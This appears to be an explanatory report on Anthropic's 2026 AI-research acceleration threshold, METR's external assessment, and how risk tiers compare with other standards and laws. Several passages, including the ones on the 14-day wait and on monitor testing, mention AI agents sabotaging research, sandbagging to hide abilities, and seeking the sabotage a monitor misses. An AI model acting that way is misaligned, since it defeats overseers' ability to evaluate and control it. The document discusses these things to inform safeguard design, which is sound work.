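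By then, however, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomy. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the entry-level job.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have chosen that answer whether they each saw a 40% chance or a 0.1% chance, but only the 0.1% estimate would support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

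Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

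METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But contacting only the people with high answers skews a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose three people misread the question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. If the company talks only to the first three, it corrects their answers, but the three low errors remain.

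The wording may have pushed answers down too. The survey's title named the safety level it would help rule in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, since developers in its own 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on work they had just finished. It was most sceptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could guess how much better it might do with more elicitation.

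A larger and more neutral survey would have fixed most of these problems, but the argument would still have been flawed, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. Such a system would fail a test of whether AI can replace researchers, but it could still make progress much faster. This objection looks stronger in hindsight, because the speed-up METR later found at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping researchers.

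METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the Risk Report, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field after months of public use. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't use it for a model it hasn't released yet. METR suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of change, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to research.

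### Just below two

Anthropic discussed acceleration directly in its public Risk Report in August, describing a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic judged this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

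Nobody can measure a company's rate of progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's statement was defensible as a best guess, but a reader of the public version would have thought the company was confident it was below the threshold, when it was close to undecided.

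In borderline cases, Anthropic's 2025 policy counted a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise. Under that rule, the private admission that a doubling was plausible would have been enough to trigger the safeguards in August.

The system cards that followed gave lower figures. thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. The lower figures don't mean that Anthropic slowed down after August, because a minimum of 1.5 is compatible with a true figure of 2 and the estimates didn't all cover the same models. METR later got a higher number than the Haiku card partly because it included models that Anthropic's staff were already using but the public had never seen.

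### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It asked how much faster the company's models were improving, how much of that acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and how much agents spent on them. They also saw records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, information on who had contributed to progress, surveys of individual teams, and forecasts for a future model. They held about 15 interviews, which left out some particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic declined a few requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

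KSL notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR still depends on these companies' goodwill to be invited to do further assessments, so its willingness to publicly contradict Anthropic's August report makes it more credible.

Counting unreleased models changed how Anthropic's progress looked. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could date each model by when most employees got access, which puts the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Someone who watched only product launches could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's progress hadn't changed much, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

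Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The newer models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

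An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose three models appear at equal intervals and solve 50, 60 and 80 tasks out of 100. If the tasks get harder in even steps, the second improvement is twice as large as the first, so progress has doubled in speed. But if the last 20 tasks solved are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could have been enough to solve them all, and the same scores would then show no acceleration.

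METR's overall estimate combined the index with other evidence, some of it not public. Most of the team concluded that, where tasks are well specified, Anthropic's models were probably getting better by October at roughly double their pace in the earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Given this range, whether Anthropic had met the threshold depends on the burden of proof. METR's evidence falls short if a company must have shown that progress has doubled before the threshold counts as met. But if the threshold counts as met unless the company can show that progress hasn't doubled, Anthropic had met it. The second rule is better for a threshold meant to give warning, because a company that waits for proof of doubling may go through several more models before it has any.

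METR warned that its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate improvement in the rest of research. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, the estimate may instead be too low because some growth rates had recently increased again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

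The restriction to well-specified tasks is probably the most serious of these caveats. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in capabilities as a whole, and a model can get much better at coding while improving slowly at judging which experiment to run.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A doubling meets Anthropic's threshold only if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR therefore had to consider what else could have made the company faster.

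METR saw Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration in progress. Compute was the obvious candidate because Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it was also growing before October 2025, and only faster growth could explain why progress sped up. If training compute tripled in each of two years, for example, it would have added about as much to progress in the first year as in the second.

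Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains METR's view that such causes might have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this was a very uncertain, subjective figure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

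The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported in October doesn't settle the question either. It came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and it was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. One researcher gave a more useful account, telling METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more ideas with AI. As Brinsa points out, faster preparation doesn't shorten the wait for a training run, and more experiments may still produce nothing useful.

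The 80% figure matters because the July policy requires progress to be double both Anthropic's fastest earlier rate and the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If the earlier rate were 100 and the current rate 200, with AI responsible for 80 of the extra 100, the rate without AI would be 120. The current rate would then be double the earlier rate but only about 1.7 times the unaided one. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to meet both conditions.

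This calculation is rough because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. The figure of 100 is therefore too high for what they could have done alone, and the true unaided rate today may be well below 120. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but the first condition was clearly harder to meet than one would think from the headline figure of 2, and 2.7 is within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR.

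Another objection concerns the compute used for experiments, as distinct from the compute used to train a finished model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips to test their ideas. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when this extra compute is counted separately.

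This could happen under the power law with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour produces 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's labour would account for about 44% of the total (0.55 × 80%).

Whether to count the extra chips as AI's contribution depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought them because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. But someone deciding how to slow the process down has reason to separate the chips from the agents, since limiting chips could remove much of the acceleration without restricting the agents. Even 44% is arguably a "substantial part" of a doubling, so Tadepalli's objection doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was below its threshold. It does make the threshold harder to meet when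 progress is compared with an unaided rate, if the company would have bought the chips even without AI's help.

### What the public could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review in May, though it could have vetoed that review altogether.

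METR kept the right to publish its broadest conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on that material. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to combine the hidden evidence into one assessment, so another competent reader might have reached a different number.

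Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new security measures it was taking.

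His second reason is a good one, because a detailed account of which methods doubled a leading company's progress would be useful to every competitor. It justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not leaving one organisation as the only outside judge. A second group of reviewers, bound by the same secrecy, could read the full report and publish only whether they agreed. thezvi would have Congress subpoena the report, which would also get it to people Anthropic hadn't chosen.

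### A warning crossed while the risk was low

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a separate judgement on the August Risk Report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

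A company that sets its threshold early enough should expect a borderline measurement while current risk is still low. In the February report and again in August, Anthropic presented its distance from the threshold alongside its view of current risk, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. A company confident that risk is low today may feel no urgency about a borderline measurement, even though the measurement concerns what its models will be able to do next year.

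Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, almost four months after 15 July. At double the earlier pace of progress, that delay is equivalent to nearly eight months. Two of the three unreleased models finished training in the meantime. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the threshold was met in time to serve as a warning, but Anthropic did not act on it until after those two models were trained.

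### The prospectus and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic made the announcement in an unusual place, the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. American companies must file this document before such a sale, setting out their business and its risks. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and an amendment that filled in most of the missing financial figures to 2 November.

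The October version treated acceleration as a possibility. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic warned investors that faster AI-assisted research could cause its models' abilities to outpace its safety measures. A further amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's report, stated that the company had met its research threshold based on the models it expected to build.

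A company can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to be careful in its prospectus than in a voluntary report. Its commercial incentives had also become more mixed. In February, crossing the threshold would mainly have meant extra work and awkward questions. By autumn, Anthropic was telling investors that its future depended on automating research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors who accept that plan may welcome news that AI has doubled the pace of progress. This doesn't make the announcement wrong, but it does mean that the announcement wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interests.

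The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, meanwhile, stated that the model had not met the threshold. As Zinner argued at the time, the two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, and a released model is evidence only about progress up to its release.

Suppose Anthropic's earlier rate was 10 index points a year, and its latest released model is 18 points above the best model of a year before. Progress up to that model is 1.8 times the earlier rate, so the model isn't evidence of a doubling. It also can't replace the company's research staff. But Anthropic's unreleased models and its forecast for the next one together imply a gain of 23 points over the following year. If AI accounts for enough of the acceleration, the company expects a doubling and has met the threshold, although no released model has.

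Anthropic was right to count expected models, since a warning based only on existing models would come late. But outsiders can't check a forecast of a model that doesn't exist. To make checking easier, Anthropic could give its predicted scores and dates to an outside evaluator, who would later compare them with the results. METR had already seen forecasts for one future model during its assessment.

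The split between company and model also makes it unclear which Risk Reports need external review. Anthropic's duty to get a heavily redacted report reviewed depends on whether the report covers a model above the research threshold, but the company's pace of progress could meet the threshold when no single model does. The same uncertainty applies to security, since someone who stole Mythos 5.2 would get a model officially below the threshold, even though it may have helped produce the acceleration. The safest interpretation is to apply the safeguards to every model that does a substantial part of the company's research, including unreleased ones.

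### What changed after the crossing

Anthropic had already begun most of the safeguards in its own plan, such as security research and full logging. The policy requires a delay only in particular competitive situations, so the announcement alone didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

In practice Anthropic went somewhat further, delaying a training run and introducing a 14-day wait before a new model may do research. Many older frameworks apply their strictest checks at release, but a new model can be working on its successor long before then. The wait addresses this gap by letting the company test the model and look for signs of sabotage while the model has no access to training code.

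Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart, so a 14-day wait would take up between a quarter and a half of the gap between models. That is a significant delay for a company in a hurry, which suggests that Anthropic takes the measure seriously. But 14 days is still short. METR needed 11 weeks to assess the company's acceleration, and a sandbagging model could hide its abilities for two weeks. The wait will be most useful if Anthropic writes down beforehand what result would extend it. Otherwise, the wait may end before the tests are finished, while a research team is waiting for its new model.

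These steps also bind only Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he proposed a law. Unlike a company policy, a law could apply the same duties to a careful developer and its least careful rival. It would also remove Anthropic's main argument for making its own safeguards weaker than the ones it recommends to everyone.

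Critics had doubted Amodei's approach before he made the proposal. thezvi observes that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but told investors that the rest of its plan for pacing development has to cover the whole industry. A sceptic can fairly object that this position lets a company get credit for wanting to slow down while it continues at double speed. Anthropic's answer is the collective action problem it cites in its policy, but nobody outside the leading companies has enough information to say how large that effect would be.

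Others object to slowing down at all. The Indian Express reports that Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September call, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Huang's view is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells the chips that faster research uses. A federal law would be hard to pass without Trump's support.

Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours legal limits on the compute that companies use for research. A limit on acceleration would be very hard to enforce, because an inspector would face the same disputes over baselines, indexes and AI's share that left METR with a range from 1.3 to 3. Counting chips would be easier, although an inspector would still have to work out which were running experiments and which were serving customers.

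## Why the tiers do not match one another or established standards

An "industry standard" can be a practice that most companies share, a document from a standards body, or a legal duty. The only standard for AI research ability is shared practice, and it is loose because some companies set thresholds at different levels and others have none. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

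Standards bodies have published general guidance on AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems but doesn't set a level of research ability. Rules in the EU, California and New York call for thresholds of some kind but let developers choose the level. So a developer that says its research tier follows industry standards has said very little about how strict the tier is.

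### One system under several schemes

Suppose an AI system leads a quarter of an AI company's research tasks under human supervision. The company's progress has doubled, largely because of the system, but the system couldn't replace the research staff. Anthropic was in much the same position in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that people still controlled the research there, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

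The table classifies the invented system by each scheme's published wording, which leaves several rows open to argument. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes the threshold in the last row as a minimum that all companies would share. A company would cross that threshold if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

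| Scheme | Placement | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Met | Progress has doubled because of automation, provided it has doubled against both of Anthropic's baselines | Logging, security research and Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, High | Probably met | The system arguably helps as much as a mid-career engineer would | High security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not met | Progress is twice as fast, not five times | No halt |
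| Google, acceleration | Met | Google's own example is twice the 2020–2024 rate | Security at about RAND level 3 and a safety review |
| Google, automation | Unclear | The system can't replace every team, but might replace one | If met, security at about RAND level 4 |
| Toh and Jain's autonomy scale (0 to 4) | Level 2 | It carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints | None from this level alone |
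| Anterola and colleagues' shared minimum | Not met | Progress is twice as fast, not five times | None, since it is a proposal |

The system meets Anthropic's only research threshold and the lower of Google's two, but falls well short of OpenAI's upper one. At double speed, a new generation of models would take ten weeks, compared with four in OpenAI's example.

The autonomy scale measures how independently the system works, so the system would move from level 2 to level 3 if the company removed the checkpoints and let it run projects for weeks, even if research went no faster. Another five-level scale can also give the same arrangement a different number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* bases its levels on the user's role, and an agent that contacts its user only for approval in specified risky situations is at level 4 of 5.

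### Where the mismatches come from

The schemes classify different things. OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, Google's acceleration level describes what happened when Google used one, and Anthropic's doubling describes the pace of a whole company. Another company that used an exact copy of the system only to answer customers' questions would meet neither Google's acceleration condition nor Anthropic's. Because Anthropic's threshold applies to the company rather than to a model, Anthropic could meet it in November although Claude Mythos 5.2 did not. Zinner reports that Anthropic called its judgement of the model uncertain.

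Thresholds for hacking have a similar problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a particular user. A model may be able to attack a well-defended target when an expert uses it but not when a novice does. Whether a model can replace a research team likewise depends on how the company runs the model.

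Google and OpenAI also compare the rate of progress with different baselines. Google uses the average for 2020 to 2024, while OpenAI uses 2024 alone. Suppose a company gained 8 index points a year from 2020 to 2023, gained 16 in 2024, and now gains 24 a year. Its current rate is 2.5 times its 2020 to 2024 average of 9.6 points, but only 1.5 times its 2024 rate.

Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions can require the same amount of extra progress, because they set different speeds over different periods. A company that moves at double speed for a year makes two years' progress, which puts it a year ahead of trend. A company that moves at five times the normal speed for three months makes 15 months' progress, which also puts it a year ahead. But a company that stays at double speed never meets the fivefold condition, even after a decade, when it is ten years ahead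 of trend.

For dangers other than automated AI research, companies also disagree about whether to compare a model with a fixed point in the past or with whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of the Forum's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies typically use two kinds of threshold. They first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they ask whether their safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or keep training it.

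The choice of baseline matters most for that later decision. In mid-2025, Anthropic compared a model's risk without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta considered only outcomes that existing tools couldn't already cause, and Microsoft and Amazon assessed how much a model added beyond what publicly available tools and information already offered. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model without comparable protection, but only after confirming that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

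A fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If every company may release a model that raises the chance of an attack by up to 10% over what is already available, eight such releases in a row can more than double that chance (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking the rule.

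Even tiers with the same name can have different consequences. OpenAI can sell a model rated High once it has enough safeguards. In the 2025 frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compared, Meta would not release a model rated High. The number of tiers also doesn't show how strict a framework is. Anthropic has one research threshold and OpenAI has two, but the invented system crosses Anthropic's threshold and falls well short of OpenAI's higher one.

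A company's own rules can also differ from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before new models may work on their successors, but its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A model's tier can also change because the developer revised its framework, even if the model stays the same. In 2025, Anthropic would have had to ask whether the invented system could do an entry-level researcher's job. A system that leads a quarter of all research tasks might well be able to. Anthropic dropped that question in February 2026, so the answer no longer affects the system's tier. A claim about a model's tier is therefore hard to interpret without the version and date of the framework.

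Research papers add their own numbered tiers, which readers can mistake for company policy. Toh and Jain address their tiers to national AI safety institutes and standards bodies, and label their curves as illustrative, not measured. Anterola and colleagues describe the figures in their model of hacking risk as their own illustrative estimates. Calling a model "Tier 3" under such a scheme doesn't oblige anyone to act until a company or regulator adopts the scheme. A real policy has an effective date and an organisation that has promised to follow it.

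### Biosafety levels, ISO 31000 and IEC 61508

The biosafety levels that inspired Anthropic's Safety Levels run from 1 to 4. Level 1 suits work with microbes that aren't known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus. The levels describe the laboratory's equipment and working practices, and staff choose one based on the organism and what they plan to do with it. For example, American guidance recommends level 2 for clinical samples containing HIV but level 3 for growing the virus in large or concentrated quantities.

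Biosafety levels are useful even though they don't specify a numerical failure rate. Microbiologists know how most dangerous organisms spread, and they have decades of experience with laboratory accidents. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that do research. A model can also become more dangerous when somebody writes better software for it, which isn't true of a virus in a freezer.

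ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is general guidance for managing risks of any kind. Under it, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria, treats the ones that are too high, and keeps reviewing the results. It doesn't set tiers or an acceptable level of risk, so an AI company could follow every step and choose a twofold research threshold, a fivefold one, or none.

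IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is much more specific. It covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective system that has to act only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range for the system's average probability of failing when needed.

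| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the tank bursts if the shut-off then fails. The operator will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shut-off may therefore fail no more than once in 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

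Engineers can then estimate whether a design is good enough. Suppose the shut-off develops a hidden fault about once in 1,000 years, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the shut-off is broken when needed is about 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If staff tested it only every four years, the chance would rise to 1 in 500, and the same equipment would fall to SIL 2.

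To do the same calculation for a research tier, a company would need to know how often something dangerous would happen without safeguards, how often the safeguards would fail, and how often a failure would lead to a disaster. It would also need a tolerable rate of disasters. Some of this can be measured, for example by staging sabotage attempts by the company's agents to test the monitor that watches them. If the monitor caught all of about 3,000 independent attempts, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind.

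But that result wouldn't be comparable with SIL 3. Unlike a corroding valve, a capable agent might look for the one kind of sabotage that the monitor misses. Nobody knows how often research agents would attempt sabotage outside staged tests, either. The acceleration thresholds are even less like a failure rate, because a doubling of progress isn't itself a failure. Researchers would need to observe many comparable companies whose progress had doubled and count how many of those doublings ended in disaster.

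The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 thresholds were mostly qualitative, except for the ones on accelerating AI research. The numbers in those thresholds describe the pace of progress and not the harm that would follow, though they may make the thresholds look the most rigorous. Assessing the risk also requires knowing how likely safeguards are to fail.

IEC 61508 handles software differently, and its approach may be a better model for AI. Programming mistakes don't appear at random as parts wear out, so engineers can't rely on a simple failure rate. Instead, the standard recommends stricter design, review and testing methods at higher levels. Even before anyone can estimate how often research agents will cause harm, AI companies could likewise agree on the checks those agents need. For AI tiers, Caputo and colleagues similarly propose using estimates of probability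 and severity where possible, scenarios of harm where such estimates don't work, and capability levels only where scenarios don't work either.

### How the companies' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, using 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

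No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most also scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done, which is a serious gap for companies whose agents work on the next model.

Stelling and her colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. At least two of them had helped write the risk management proposal from which they drew their criteria, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework is from their own view of good practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

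Their finding that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification has held up better. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or just made its promises easier to keep. This is a particular problem for research thresholds, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all rewritten at least once.

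### What the law requires

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues note. Signatories must define measurable tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. The code lists automated AI research among the model capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control mentions systems that create or improve AI models on their own. But the code doesn't specify how much research ability should move a model into a higher tier.

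California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers may use several tiers, but the law doesn't require it. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident.

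SB 53 doesn't name automated AI research or count a doubling of progress as an incident. It can still cover research agents, because it requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies that fear such fines have a reason to promise less or to make their promises vaguer.

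New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators have amended it to bring it close to California's law, and Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for its definition of catastrophic harm. Like California's law, the act doesn't set a threshold for automated AI research, so in both states the legal effect of crossing a research threshold depends largely on what the company has promised to do in response.

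### One standard or several

The main argument for a single standard is that outsiders could compare companies and add up the risks they impose. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the risk from all developers together. If five companies each accept an independent 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, the total is about 1 in 200 per year. Nobody can calculate this total if one company describes its risk as "low", another reports that its model is below High, and a third has no threshold.

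A standard could also reduce the pressure on careful companies to match the least careful. It would quickly gain some legal force too, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

Anterola and colleagues show what a common research threshold might look like. They would fit a trend to scores on Epoch AI's capability index over a fixed period, such as 2024, and compare each company's latest gains with that trend. Using Anthropic's version of the index, they calculated that Claude Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Claude Opus 4.5 in 134 days. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. Mythos scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to cross the proposed threshold.

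This method is simple, and outsiders could check most of it. It also avoids the dispute over how much of a speed-up came from AI, since the paper argues that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever the cause. But the fivefold level is a poor choice for a warning. It comes from looking for a minimum that the three main companies have in effect already accepted, which favours the least demanding of their thresholds. A company moving at four times its old rate could then cite an official standard to say it was below the threshold. The paper also acknowledges that the measure covers only past progress, and that companies could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

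Variety among frameworks is easiest to justify while nobody knows which measure to use. If regulators had adopted Magic's LiveCodeBench threshold for everyone in 2024, leading models would have passed it by 2025, and regulators would have needed a new one. Even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, could only place the company's acceleration within a wide range. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that differences between frameworks hinder coordination but may also help show which approaches work best.

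However, people can learn from this variety only if companies report comparable results, so standardising the reporting before the thresholds would make sense. Each company could give its rate of progress against the same two past periods, count unreleased models from the date its staff got access to them, and state which tasks its models lead and how it weighted those tasks. Outsiders could then work out where a company stands under every published scheme, while each company kept its own triggers. Companies could give figures that might help rivals to a regulator in confidence.

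Standards for security could come sooner, because the main research tiers already call for better protection of model weights. An auditor doesn't need to determine how fast AI research is moving to test whether a company's security would stop a criminal group. Security standards are also needed more. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that AI companies had done less to fulfil their commitment on protecting model weights than any other voluntary commitment the study examined.
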